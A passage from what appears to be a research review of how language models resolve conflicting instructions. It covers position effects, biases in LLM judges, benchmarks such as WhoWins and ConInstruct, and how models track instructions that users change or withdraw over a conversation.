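| 2 | Team update: Waterfall | Official guideline: Agile |
| 3 | Official guideline: Waterfall | Team update: Agile |
| 4 | Team update: Agile | Official guideline: Waterfall |

Let *e*ᵢ be the log-odds of "Waterfall" over "Agile" in version *i*. The average of all four gives the model's overall bias toward the word "Waterfall". "Waterfall" comes last in versions 1 and 4, so the effect of position is (*e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃ + *e*₄) / 4. The word comes from the team update in versions 1 and 2, so the effect of the source is (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃ − *e*₄) / 4. Versions 1 and 2 alone are enough to estimate the effect of position, but not to separate a bias toward "Waterfall" from a bias toward team updates.

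These results are in nats, the unit of log-odds when the logarithm is natural. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The study reports half-effects, the distance from a neutral midpoint to either extreme. The *p* in the earlier equations is also a half-effect, but here the sign is reversed, so a negative number means primacy. Across ten sets of wordings, the half-effect of position ranged from −0.172 nats (95% interval −0.278 to −0.066) to −0.884 (−1.074 to −0.708). Between two otherwise equal words, the weakest effect would give the first word a 54% chance and the strongest 71%. The full swing from first to last is twice the half-effect, so it ranged from 0.34 to 1.77 nats.

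Since the disagreement between the documents was the same throughout, the fivefold range is a reason not to quote a single value of *p* for a model. The effect was largest for documents with bland titles and identical sentences, and smallest for documents with different sentences under titles that named a source. In the study's main comparison of source and position, where the sentences also sounded official or new, the half-effect of position was −0.265 nats (−0.421 to −0.137) and the half-effect of source was 1.054 nats (0.907 to 1.258), in favor of the team update over the official guideline.

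In pilot runs without the four-way balancing, Gemma 4's bias toward certain words produced a false swing of 1.58 nats. This is about three times the model's full position swing of 0.53 nats, and more than enough to ruin the measurement. The study gives the ratio as six because it divides the false swing by a half-effect, which is easy to confuse with a full swing.

The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the 13 word pairs that passed the study's checks. All were English project-management terms, and the study tested only one version of one model. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that wording changes the size of a position effect than they are of how large the effect will be in other settings.

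### How measurements go wrong

Models don't always follow one of the conflicting instructions. They may ask a question, combine the two or do nothing. Researchers often leave such replies out and report shares of the decided replies, the ones that clearly follow one instruction. This can mislead when the order also affects how often a model decides. NORC found such an effect in a question about sexual orientation, where fewer people chose "I don't know the answer" if "Straight" was the first option than if "Gay or lesbian" was. Here is an invented example for two instructions, with 100 replies in each order:

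| | Follows A | Follows B | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comes first | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B comes first | 36 | 54 | 10 |

The model follows A in 80% of decided replies when A comes first and in 40% when it comes second, as in the earlier example. Yet across all replies, it follows A almost equally often in both orders. Moving B to the front mainly makes the model follow B in cases where it would otherwise not have decided.

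The difference can be large. In *Position, Role or Label?*, an operator's instruction placed first won 62.94% of the decided replies from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, but only 34.57% of all usable replies. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 75.73% and 51.03%. The first figure for each model measures how often the operator's instruction wins when the model picks one, and the second measures how often the operator gets what it asked for across all usable replies.

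Repeated replies to the same scenario can make a result look more certain than it is. If the 200 replies in the main example were independent, the 95% intervals for *c* and *p* would each extend about 0.32 either side of the estimate. But if they came from ten scenarios with 20 replies each, replies to the same scenario would tend to agree, since they share the same wording and pair of options. With a correlation of 0.5 between those replies, a standard formula from survey statistics gives an effective sample size of 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 19. The 200 replies would then estimate A's balanced share across scenarios in general about as precisely as 19 independent replies. Collecting more replies to the same ten scenarios would make the result more precise for those scenarios but would not show how the model responds to others.

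*Position, Role or Label?* resamples whole scenarios, so that the three replies it collected for most trials stay together. To guard against chance patterns, it also splits its 1,080 scenarios in half, looks for patterns in one half and tests them on the other. This matters because the study runs more than 2,000 statistical tests, and about 5% of them would look significant by chance if there were no real effects.

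Using a second model to judge which instruction a reply followed can add another order effect to the one under study. A judge that reads "Instruction 1: camelCase. Instruction 2: snake_case. Which did the reply follow?" may favor the first answer, and its bias would then look like primacy in the model being tested. A few lines of code can check field names instead, and *Position, Role or Label?* used code to score every reply. Qualities such as tone or helpfulness are harder to check with code.

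Judges also differ a great deal. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a position coefficient, much like *p*, for each judge from pairs of texts shown in both orders. Negative values mean a preference for the second text. On a set of summaries, the coefficient was near zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.11), −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second 794 times and the first once.

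The direction of the bias can also change for the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the response it saw first in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, whereas in *BayesJudge* it favored the second. Prompt layout may explain some of these reversals. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested placing the original article after the two summaries and before them. With the article after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck with the second position 3.6 times as often as the first. With the article before them, it stuck with the first position 52 times as often as the second. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Subtracting a bias measured in one layout from results obtained in the other could therefore make those results worse.

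Asking a judge to score one reply at a time doesn't avoid order effects entirely. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the scores and criteria in the judge's instructions also affects the result.

Finally, an instruction's role or label may change along with its position, as in benchmarks that always put the system message first. *Position, Role or Label?* separates role from position by putting the same operator text, with the same label, in either the real system message or a user message, and either before or after the instruction it conflicts with. Comparing before with after shows the effect of position, and comparing the two kinds of message shows the effect of role.

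Some of this confounding comes from the chat format itself. Qwen 3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, rejects a system message that isn't first, so one of the four versions can't be built for it. The formats in the study also place tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the operator's text to a user message changes both its role and its position relative to those descriptions.

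### Correcting an estimate and correcting a decision

The usual correction for order effects is to average over orders. Surveys do this by randomizing the order of the options, so that none gains an advantage in the total by always being first. Pew Research Center points out that this spreads order effects randomly rather than eliminating them. One respondent may still pick honesty because it is near the top of the card, but another sees it near the bottom, and the two distortions roughly offset each other in the published percentage.

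Benchmarks and model judges can also randomize order. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had models rank five responses at a time, in a new random order for each call. Without position bias, the response in each position would be ranked first 20% of the time, but the actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. Randomizing the order keeps this small bias from favoring any one of the five models that wrote the responses.

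When a judge compares only two texts, it can see each pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict if it is the same in both orders and recording a tie otherwise. This rule is easy to apply but can discard many verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers led to inconsistent verdicts in 25% of comparisons by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% by the older Llama 3 8B. The loss is even greater when a ranking needs several comparisons. For some judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, fewer than a fifth of the groups of three summaries had a consistent winner in all three pairs.

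Letting the judge call two summaries equal and having it reflect before choosing reduced disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% in that study. Disagreement here includes cases in which the judge said "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. Excluding these cases would have made the method look better than it was, because a judge could turn many of its full reversals into these partial ones without becoming more consistent.

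If one answer is right, researchers can use a stricter measure that requires the model to be correct in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) counts a judge as correct only when it finds the better response in both orders. Suppose that in the main example A is the instruction the model should follow. The model is then right 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, for an average accuracy of 60%. If its replies in the two orders are independent, it gets both right only 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4). For a safety rule, the lower figure is more informative, because the operator can't count on a favorable order.

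All of these methods correct an estimate, but a deployed model has to make a decision. The invoicing company's model always reads its two casing lines in the order they appear in the company's setup text. If camelCase is A and comes first, customers will get camelCase 80% of the time. The balanced share of 60% is useful for comparing the two instructions, but it averages over both orders, and each customer's request contains only one. Shuffling the lines for each request would make the real share 60% too, but it would also make the company's invoices less consistent.

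The company could run each request in both orders and compare the results. In the example, if the two runs are independent, both would choose camelCase 32% of the time and both would choose snake_case 12% of the time. They would disagree in the remaining 56%, and the company would need another way to break the tie. More runs would make the majority more stable, but it would settle on whichever style the model prefers once position cancels out. Here that is camelCase, because *c*, which measures the model's pull toward camelCase, is positive. If the company wanted snake_case, removing the position effect would only make the model choose the wrong style more consistently.

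Repeated runs also multiply the computation required. They are practical when the output is a field name, because software can generate several versions before using one. A model that sends emails or deletes files can't act under both instruction orders and average the results, so any comparison has to happen before it acts.

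## Two instructions of equal rank, in one message and in two

OpenAI's Model Spec says that a later message overrides an earlier one of equal rank, but it has no clear rule for two conflicting instructions in the same message. In tests of 14 open-weight models, the first of two conflicting instructions usually won when both were in one message, and often lost when they were in separate messages. ConInstruct, a benchmark that tested other models on other kinds of instruction, found that the later instruction did better even within one message.

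### The WhoWins benchmark

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) introduces WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that can't all be followed. The tasks ask a model to call a tool, write a file somewhere, format some output, carry out three steps in some order, or decide whether to go ahead with a restricted action. One formatting scenario extends the invoicing company's problem from two casing styles to five. The model has to write the response for an "accounts" page, and each of five instructions demands a different style.

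Agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios one at a time from a written guide, and the researchers reviewed every batch. The guide required that no option suit the task better than the others. For example, the competing tools all do the same work and return the same result. This keeps the effect of content (*c* in the earlier equations) small, which makes the effect of position easier to see. Order therefore probably matters more in WhoWins than it would between instructions of unequal merit.

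Each instruction comes from one of five sources:

- The operator's policy and the repository's configuration share the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss), each under its own label.
- The user's instruction is a plain user message with no label.
- The tool result comes back from a configuration reader that the model appears to have called already.
- The memory note is a user message under the label "Your saved note from an earlier session."

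Each instruction is worded the same whichever source it comes from. Each option also comes from each source about equally often across the trials, so a source can't be followed more often merely because it has the more popular option.

Laddha and colleagues tested 12 Qwen models from two generations, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and the two gpt-oss models. The models range from 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters. The Qwen models can answer with or without reasoning first, and the researchers tested them both ways. The gpt-oss models always reason, so there were 26 configurations in all. The researchers ran seven experiments and sent nearly every trial three times, which produced 1,887,356 scored replies. The percentages below are shares of decided replies unless otherwise noted.

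### Moving two lines into one message

One of the seven experiments isolates the effect of the boundary between messages. It uses 270 scenarios in which the user's instruction conflicts with the memory note. In one layout, the instruction and the note are in the same message as the task, just above it. In the other, each has its own user message and the task follows in a third. The researchers ran both layouts with the instruction first and with the note first.

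Depending on the configuration, the first instruction won 72% to 95% of decided replies when both instructions were in one message, and 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Reasoning | First line wins, one message | First line wins, two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 86% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 85% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | off | 85% | 63% |
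| Qwen3.5-9B | on | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | off | 90% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | on | 85% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | on | 76% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | on | 75% | 53% |

When the two instructions were moved from one message into separate messages, the share of conflicts won by the first instruction fell by 20 to 61 points in all 26 configurations. In 16 of them, the drop was large enough that the later message won most conflicts. The first message still won most conflicts in six, all Qwen 3.5, and neither message clearly won in the remaining four.

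These effects are large. If two instructions are otherwise equal, a first-position share of 90% corresponds to a *p* of about 2.2, compared with 0.17 to 0.88 for Gemma 4 in the earlier study. At that *p*, an instruction with a strong content advantage (a *c* of 3) would win 99% of the time when it came first but only 69% when it came second.

The layout may exaggerate the first line's advantage, because the user's line has no label and a model could mistake it for part of the memory note directly above it. But the first line also had the advantage when the operator's policy and the repository's configuration, which are both labeled, conflicted inside the system message. The second line won only 11% to 36% of the time. If an operator adds a conflicting rule at the bottom of the system message, these models would therefore mostly follow the older rule.

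With reasoning on, 10 of the 12 Qwen models favored the first line less when both instructions were in one message, though models still followed the first line in most conflicts. The sampling settings also changed when reasoning was on, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

In separate messages, many of the Qwen models behave roughly as the Model Spec's supersession rule prescribes, while OpenAI's own gpt-oss models choose the first and second instructions about equally often. A first-position share of 53% could mean that a model picks almost at random or that it nearly always follows the same source wherever that source appears. Other WhoWins trials make the second explanation less likely, because the user and the memory note won about equally often in most configurations. It's also debatable whether supersession should apply here, since a note from an earlier session is older than the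 user's request even when it comes later in the input.

### Order across messages, and where the task comes

A larger experiment paired conflicting instructions from the user, tool and memory sources, in both orders and always in separate messages. The later instruction won 69% to 89% of the time in Qwen 3, 60% to 81% in Qwen 3.5 and 51% to 58% in gpt-oss. The result was statistically indistinguishable from an even split only for gpt-oss-120b.

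These three sources aren't all of equal rank, because the instruction hierarchy puts tool output below the user. If models respected that, the user's line would beat the tool's in either order. Averaged over both orders, the user won 53% to 73% of these conflicts in Qwen 3, 60% to 79% in Qwen 3.5 and 69% to 77% in gpt-oss. Part of that advantage doesn't depend on conflict, since most configurations also followed an unopposed instruction more often when it came from the user than when a tool returned it. In Qwen3-14B without reasoning, order mattered far more than rank: the later line won 89% of all these conflicts, while the user beat the tool only 53% of the time.

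The position of the task changes these results considerably. Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the later line 96% of the time when the task came before or between the two conflicting lines, but 75% when the task came after both. Putting the task after both lines lowered this rate by 17 to 29 percentage points across Qwen 3, 3 to 35 points in Qwen 3.5, and 6 to 11 points in gpt-oss, though the gpt-oss drop could be chance.

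Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it. This is plausible because a person who says "Write the invoice record" and then "Use snake_case" is probably amending the request, whereas two style rules given before any request look like general background. But the position of the task can't explain the difference between one message and two, because the task came last in both layouts of that experiment.

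### Forecasting larger conflicts from pairs

Five sources form ten pairs, and testing each pair is easier than testing every larger combination in every order. Predictions from pairs can fail, as the invented rankings in the previous section showed, so Laddha and colleagues measured how well they work in practice. They fitted choice models, including a Luce-style model with a position term, to the pairs alone and used them to predict conflicts among three and five sources.

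The table shows how good the forecasts were on a scale from 0% to 100%. A forecast scores 0% if it gives every instruction the same chance, and 100% if it matches a forecast based on how often each source actually won, for each set of sources in each order.

| Family | Knowing only the order of the conflicting lines | Also knowing where the task is |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 50–62% | 60–76% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5–50% | 19–62% |
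| gpt-oss | 1–27% | 6–32% |

Including the position of the task improved the forecast in all 26 configurations. Results from pairs of instructions predict larger conflicts fairly well for Qwen 3, mostly because its models tend to follow whatever comes last, but poorly for gpt-oss. Adding a separate strength for each source improved the forecast for both gpt-oss models and 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations.

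A forecast can score well on this scale and still be wrong about many individual replies. Even the forecast that defines 100% correctly predicted the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies, because results also vary with the scenario, the position of the task and chance.

To test what happens when several sources agree, the researchers also split three to five sources into two camps, each asking for a different option. Adding up the strengths of the sources in each camp predicted that the larger camp would win about 68% to 69% of the time, and it won 66% to 75%. Agreement therefore gave an instruction little weight beyond the combined strengths of its sources.

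### ConInstruct's opposite result

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests conflicts inside a single user prompt. Its prompts began as 100 simple requests, such as writing an email or planning a trip. GPT-4o then added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, which lengthened the average prompt to about 139 words. For each prompt, GPT-4o also wrote constraints that contradicted the existing ones. For example, it might add a requirement of at least ten sentences to a prompt for an email of exactly five. Human annotators corrected the results and removed ambiguous conflicts.

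To test order, He and colleagues placed the new constraint either before or after the original one in conflicts over content, keywords and phrases, with 100 prompts for each type and position. Models followed each constraint more often when it came second. This is a recency effect, whereas WhoWins found strong primacy inside one message.

The two tests differ in many ways:

| | WhoWins, one-message test | ConInstruct, order test |
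|---|---|---|
| Models in the benchmark | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5, gpt-oss | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and others |
| What the instructions control | Tool, file location, format, order of steps, refusal | Content, keywords, phrases |
| Form of the conflict | Two short lines | An original constraint within a longer prompt, and a new one |
| Position of the task | After both lines | Normally at the start of the prompt |
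| Scoring | Code | GPT-4o as judge |
| Replies that fully satisfy neither | Left out of the shares | Count against both constraints |

### What could explain the disagreement

The position of the task is a plausible explanation. In WhoWins, both lines come before the task. A ConInstruct prompt usually opens with the task ("Send an email to a software developer"), so a constraint added at the end can read as a change of mind. In the WhoWins trials that used separate messages, Qwen models followed the later line more often when it came after the task. But nobody has shown that this happens inside one message, where the effect would have to be strong enough to turn a large primacy effect into recency.

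The two benchmarks also test entirely different models, which may matter because research on lists of constraints suggests that Claude and Gemini favor late items while most other models favor early ones. ConInstruct includes Claude and Gemini models, and WhoWins includes neither.

A third possibility is that the kind of instruction matters. *Position, Role or Label?* reports that in PRIME, a 2026 benchmark by Javed and colleagues, the type of conflict affected the behavior of five open-weight models more than model size did. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave models sets of constraints that were impossible to satisfy together and checked which ones the replies still met. Some simple yes-or-no constraints were met in more than half of the replies, and one in 93%. Constraints that required a precise count throughout the text were met in only 1%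 to 3%. In one contradictory pair, the same constraint was met 82% to 89% of the time, regardless of how many compatible constraints surrounded the pair. Position could therefore matter more or less depending on which kinds of constraint conflict.

The surrounding text can change order effects too. Another WhoWins experiment placed the instructions from 50 scenarios inside realistic requests, files and notes, still in separate messages. This raised the later line's share by 25 points in Qwen3.5-122B without reasoning and by 10 to 12 points in gpt-oss. Across all 26 configurations, however, the share rose in 10 and fell in 6.

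Partial compliance is a weaker explanation. If one constraint requires a keyword at least three times and another forbids it, a reply that uses the word once satisfies neither, and ConInstruct counts it against both. If order changed only how often this happened, both constraints should have been satisfied more often in one of the two orders, but each was satisfied more often when it came later.

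WhoWins leaves out undecided replies, which makes the first line's share larger than it would be across all replies but probably doesn't reverse the result. In the larger experiment, Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning chose an option in 86% of its usable replies. If it chose one equally often in the one-message test, the first line would win about 77% of all usable replies there and the second about 9%. The result is less certain for gpt-oss-20b, which chose an option in only 46% of its usable replies in the larger experiment.

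Errors by the judge in ConInstruct matter more if the order effect is small. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human annotators on 90 of 100 cases. The conflicting constraints were labeled "Instruction 1" and "Instruction 2" in its prompt, so it may have had a position bias. If the original constraint was always number 1, this bias would be similar in both orders and largely cancel out when they are compared. If the numbers followed the order in the tested models' prompt, the judge's bias could be mistaken for a recency effect in those models.

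Researchers could test whether the task's position explains the disagreement by repeating the WhoWins one-message test with the task moved to the top of the message and everything else unchanged. With 270 scenarios, two orders and three replies each, this would take 1,620 replies per configuration. If the later line now won, the task's position would be enough to explain the disagreement, but if the first line still won, it would not be enough for those models.

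To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would need to run the same models on both benchmarks. If GPT-4o and Claude favored the later instruction on the WhoWins scenarios, that would point to the models as the cause, whereas the same preference in Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss on the ConInstruct prompts would point to the instructions or the surrounding text. Researchers should also swap the original and new constraints, so that each appears in the running text in some prompts and as an added line in others. Code can check most keyword and phrase constraints, which would avoid judge errors there. The results should report separately any replies that satisfy neither constraint.

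### Lists of compatible constraints

More research exists on the order of instructions that a model can follow together. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, combined 200 tasks with sets of seven constraints and used rules to screen out conflicts. They tested each set in 12 orders, for 24,000 prompts. They measured the difficulty of a constraint by how often models failed to follow it, then scored each order by comparing every pair of constraints in it:

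(pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier constraint first) / all pairs

The score is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. Most models did better with the hard constraints first. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct met 53% of the constraints in the easy-to-hard order and 61% in the hard-to-easy order. It met 28% of the constraints on the reply's language, which were among the harder ones, when the hard constraints came last and 67% when they came first. Its compliance with content constraints, which were among the easier ones, fell from 81% to 75% as they moved toward the end. Its compliance with length constraints barely improved, staying near 30% in both orders.

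Zeng and colleagues also gave the constraints one message at a time, with the model replying after each, and scored only the final reply. The order of the constraints mattered more in this setup. In the easy-to-hard order, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct met 81% of the content constraints, which came early, when the whole list was in one message, but only 17% when the list was split. For the language constraints, which came late, splitting the list raised the share met from 28% to 64%. Splitting two conflicting lines into separate messages had a similar effect in WhoWins, but the comparison is loose because the model in Zeng and colleagues' test was also revising its own earlier replies.

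In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested lists of up to 20 constraints. Most models followed early constraints more reliably, but Mixtral-8x7B and the Claude and Gemini models they tested followed later ones more reliably. Claude and Gemini's compliance spiked at the 19th constraint and dropped abruptly at the 20th, rather than improving steadily toward the end. Nearly all models also did worse once a prompt had more than 15 constraints.

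These results are only indirect evidence about conflicts. When a model follows the first of seven compatible constraints and misses the last, it has overlooked an instruction it could have followed. When two instructions conflict, the model has to break at least one, even if it has taken full account of both. A model could therefore often miss late items in a long list and still treat the later of two contradictory lines as a correction.

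The distinction isn't always sharp, because constraints that are compatible in principle can still be hard to combine. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call these cases "soft conflicts", such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They measured soft conflict by giving a model two instructions at a time and counting how often it failed to follow both. Their average conflict score for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.24 for sets of two instructions to 2.03 for sets of ten, while the share of instructions the model followed fell from 88% to 66%. Some of the order effects in lists may therefore involve real conflict between constraints. Their data can't show how much, because they shuffled the instructions to keep order from affecting their results.

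### Models rarely mention the conflict

Models rarely point out conflicting instructions. If they did, operators and users could correct the conflicts, and order would do less harm. In WhoWins, between 0.1% and 2.9% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, and gpt-oss did so most often. WhoWins used code to search the answers for set word patterns, so it may have missed unusual phrasings, and it didn't examine the models' reasoning. In one reply that did mention a conflict, Qwen3.5-27B listed all five conflicting instructions and said it would follow the most immediate and explicit one, which was the user's.

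Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 also followed the earlier line more often in replies that mentioned the conflict or hedged. Qwen 3 did so in 33% of those replies and 13% of the others, and Qwen 3.5 in 44% and 28%. This doesn't show that noticing a conflict makes a model favor earlier instructions, because the replies came from different scenarios and few of them mentioned a conflict.

He and colleagues found much higher rates in Claude models. With one or two conflicts in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about a conflict in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict openly in 9%. GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. The Claude models were more likely to mention a conflict when the prompt contained more of them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six.

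The 2.9% and 45% figures measure different things. WhoWins reports mentions of a conflict only among replies that follow one of the instructions, so it excludes replies that only ask which one to follow. Such replies make up most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45%. Among its other replies, the model mentioned a conflict about 14% of the time (9 out of 64). That is still well above any rate in WhoWins, but the models and tasks were also different.

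Models often don't mention conflicts they can detect. When He and colleagues asked directly whether a prompt contained a conflict, Qwen2.5-32B detected nearly every case with more than two conflicts, but it almost never mentioned them when carrying out the same kind of prompt. Telling models to check for conflicts first made them ask for clarification more often, but it also caused false alarms. GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of prompts with one conflict, up from 1%, but also in 40% of prompts with no conflict. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rates with the check were 84% and 22%.

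## Instructions that change during a conversation

When a user changes a request partway through a conversation, models should usually follow the later instruction, and in simple cases they do. In *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, models scored 84.2 when a formatting rule in the current message contradicted the user's previous message, and 85.9 when nothing contradicted the rule. The paper attributes this behavior to training on conversations in which users change their requests.

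Besides replacing one request with another, users withdraw requests, make exceptions for a single reply, set conditions, and consider changes that they then reject. A model that always favored the latest instruction would get several of these wrong.

### The states of an instruction

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, gives every instruction in a conversation one of six states, which can change at each turn.

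| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | It applies now | The user asked for camelCase and hasn't changed it |
| Superseded | A newer instruction or an exception has displaced it | camelCase, after "use snake_case instead" |
| Revoked | The user has withdrawn it for good | "Add a notes field", after "drop the notes field" |
| Expired | It covered a limited period that has ended | "snake_case for this record only", one record later |
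| Dormant | Its condition isn't met | "Use snake_case for Python", while the user works in JavaScript |
| Conflict | It lost to an instruction of higher rank | The user's snake_case, when the operator requires camelCase |

A temporary exception to an instruction is easy to confuse with a revocation. If a user who has asked for camelCase later says "Just this once, use snake_case," snake_case applies to one record, and camelCase applies again after that. A model that treats the exception as permanent will get every later record wrong.

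Yang argues that a priority score can't replace these states, because a revoked instruction should have no effect even when nothing opposes it.

Yang also sorts the situations that a new message can create into twelve types. Five are changes by the user: an explicit override, an implicit override, a revocation, an exception and a conditional instruction. "Use snake_case instead" is an explicit override, while "name the fields the way Python programmers do" would be an implicit one. Three types involve rank: a harmless clash with a higher-ranked source, a malicious clash with one, and a request that follows a loss of privileges. Another type covers instructions of the same kind that exclude each other, and another covers demands that nobody could satisfy. In the last two types, the model can follow both instructions, so there is no conflict. Yang included them so that models would also see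 turns in which nothing should change.

### Omission and residue

Yang distinguishes omission, which is breaking an instruction that is in force, from residue, which is still reflecting one that no longer applies. A test that only checks current instructions will miss residue. For example, if the user has withdrawn a request for a notes field, a record that still has one may satisfy every current instruction.

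Broadly, residue results from too much primacy, because the model sticks to an old instruction, and omission results from too much recency, because newer text displaces an instruction that still applies. But the match isn't exact, as these cases show:

| What the user does | Correct reply | Too much primacy | Too much recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces camelCase with snake_case | snake_case | camelCase (residue of the old rule, omission of the new one) | No error |
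| Asks for a notes field, then withdraws the request | No notes field | Notes field (residue) | No error |
| Sets camelCase, allows snake_case for one record, then asks for another record | camelCase | No error | snake_case (residue of the exception, omission of the original rule) |
| Sets camelCase, suggests snake_case, then rejects the idea | camelCase | No error | snake_case (omission) |

An earlier instruction can also govern how the model should read later ones. Suppose a user writes, "Let's play Simon says. Only follow a naming instruction if it starts with 'Simon says'." The next message is "Simon says use camelCase", and the model returns a record with the field `invoiceDate`. The user then writes, "Now use snake_case and show me the record again." The field name should still be `invoiceDate`, because the new naming instruction doesn't start with "Simon says". A crude version of the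 supersession rule would give `invoice_date`, since the last message contradicts the one before it and has the same rank. But the user hasn't changed their mind about the naming style and is testing whether the model follows the rules of the game.

If the user next writes, "I'm tired of this game, please use snake_case from here on", the model should switch, even though this message doesn't start with "Simon says" either. The earlier message also asked for snake_case and was also the latest when it arrived, but it was part of the game, which this message ends.

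### How often models make each error

Residue is harder to measure than omission. If a reply doesn't use the word "I" after a user withdraws the rule "do not use the first person", the model might still be following the old rule or might just not have needed the word. Yang therefore counts only cancelled instructions that would leave something visible in the reply. If a new limit of 800 words replaces one of 500, a 400-word reply meets both, so Yang doesn't count it as residue.

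Yang trained three Qwen3 models on simulated 30-turn dialogues to write out the state of each instruction before answering. The rewards penalized both errors. The table shows the models' results on *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations in which users add and replace constraints.

| Model | Turns with every constraint met, before and after training | Points lost over 30 turns, before and after training |
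|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51%, 57% | 17.5, 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63%, 71% | 15.9, 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56%, 77% | 32.5, 3.0 |

Before training, the largest of the three models started with the highest score and ended with the lowest, so size alone didn't help it keep track. The training clearly helped, but Yang didn't compare these models with ones trained on the same dialogues without the written states, so part of the gain may come from practice with long conversations. Yang also didn't report separate rates of omission and residue for each model.

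Models sometimes stop following an instruction even when no newer one has been given. In *SEQUOR*, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns even when the model had only one constraint to follow.

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measured separately how often Llama-3.1-8B missed current constraints and how often it followed withdrawn ones. Over 240 conversations of four to eight turns, the model met 79% of current constraints and still followed 11% of withdrawn ones. Compliance with current constraints fell from 89% at the first turn to 65% at the eighth. The 11% missed at the first turn can't be due to changed instructions, since the user hadn't changed any yet.

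A model can correctly list which instructions apply and still follow ones that have been withdrawn. Varshney and Yadav trained Llama to write down the active and withdrawn constraints. It did so correctly on 92% of turns, but its rate of residue (replies that still followed withdrawn constraints) rose from 11% to 26%. Further training, which contrasted these replies with ones that didn't follow withdrawn constraints, cut the rate to 4%.

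*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) found that residue, where a model keeps following a withdrawn instruction, depends on how many similar instructions are present. Each instruction asked for one extra, empty function in a program, and the user later withdrew one of them. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1% of programs when there had been two such instructions, 24% with five and 40% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in about 600 programs each. Qwen3-8B's error appeared in the same turn as the withdrawal and didn't become more common as the conversation continued.

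Reminding a model which instructions the user has withdrawn can reduce or increase residue. In Zhu's test, a one-sentence note about the withdrawal lowered Qwen3-8B's residue from 13.5% to 8.7%. But when Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained Llama a list that included withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, residue was 38%, compared with 15% when the list contained only active rules. Such a reminder tells the model that a rule has been withdrawn, but it also repeats the rule. The models and formats differed, so these results don't show which effect is usually stronger.

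*Nothing to See Here* (2026) tested four models on writing documents that had to leave out a particular item. Moving the exclusion from the first of five messages to the last raised the share of documents with traces of the item by 15.5 percentage points. The share rose by another 15.9 points when the user had first introduced the item and then withdrawn it.

### Early commitments

Models can also hold on to their own early answers. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one math problem, the user first asked how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later gave the number of snowballs he wanted, how fast he made them and how fast they melted. These pieces did not contradict each other.

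Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the model received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main cause.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between those and the worst runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on those answers. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those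 in between, which combines primacy with recency.

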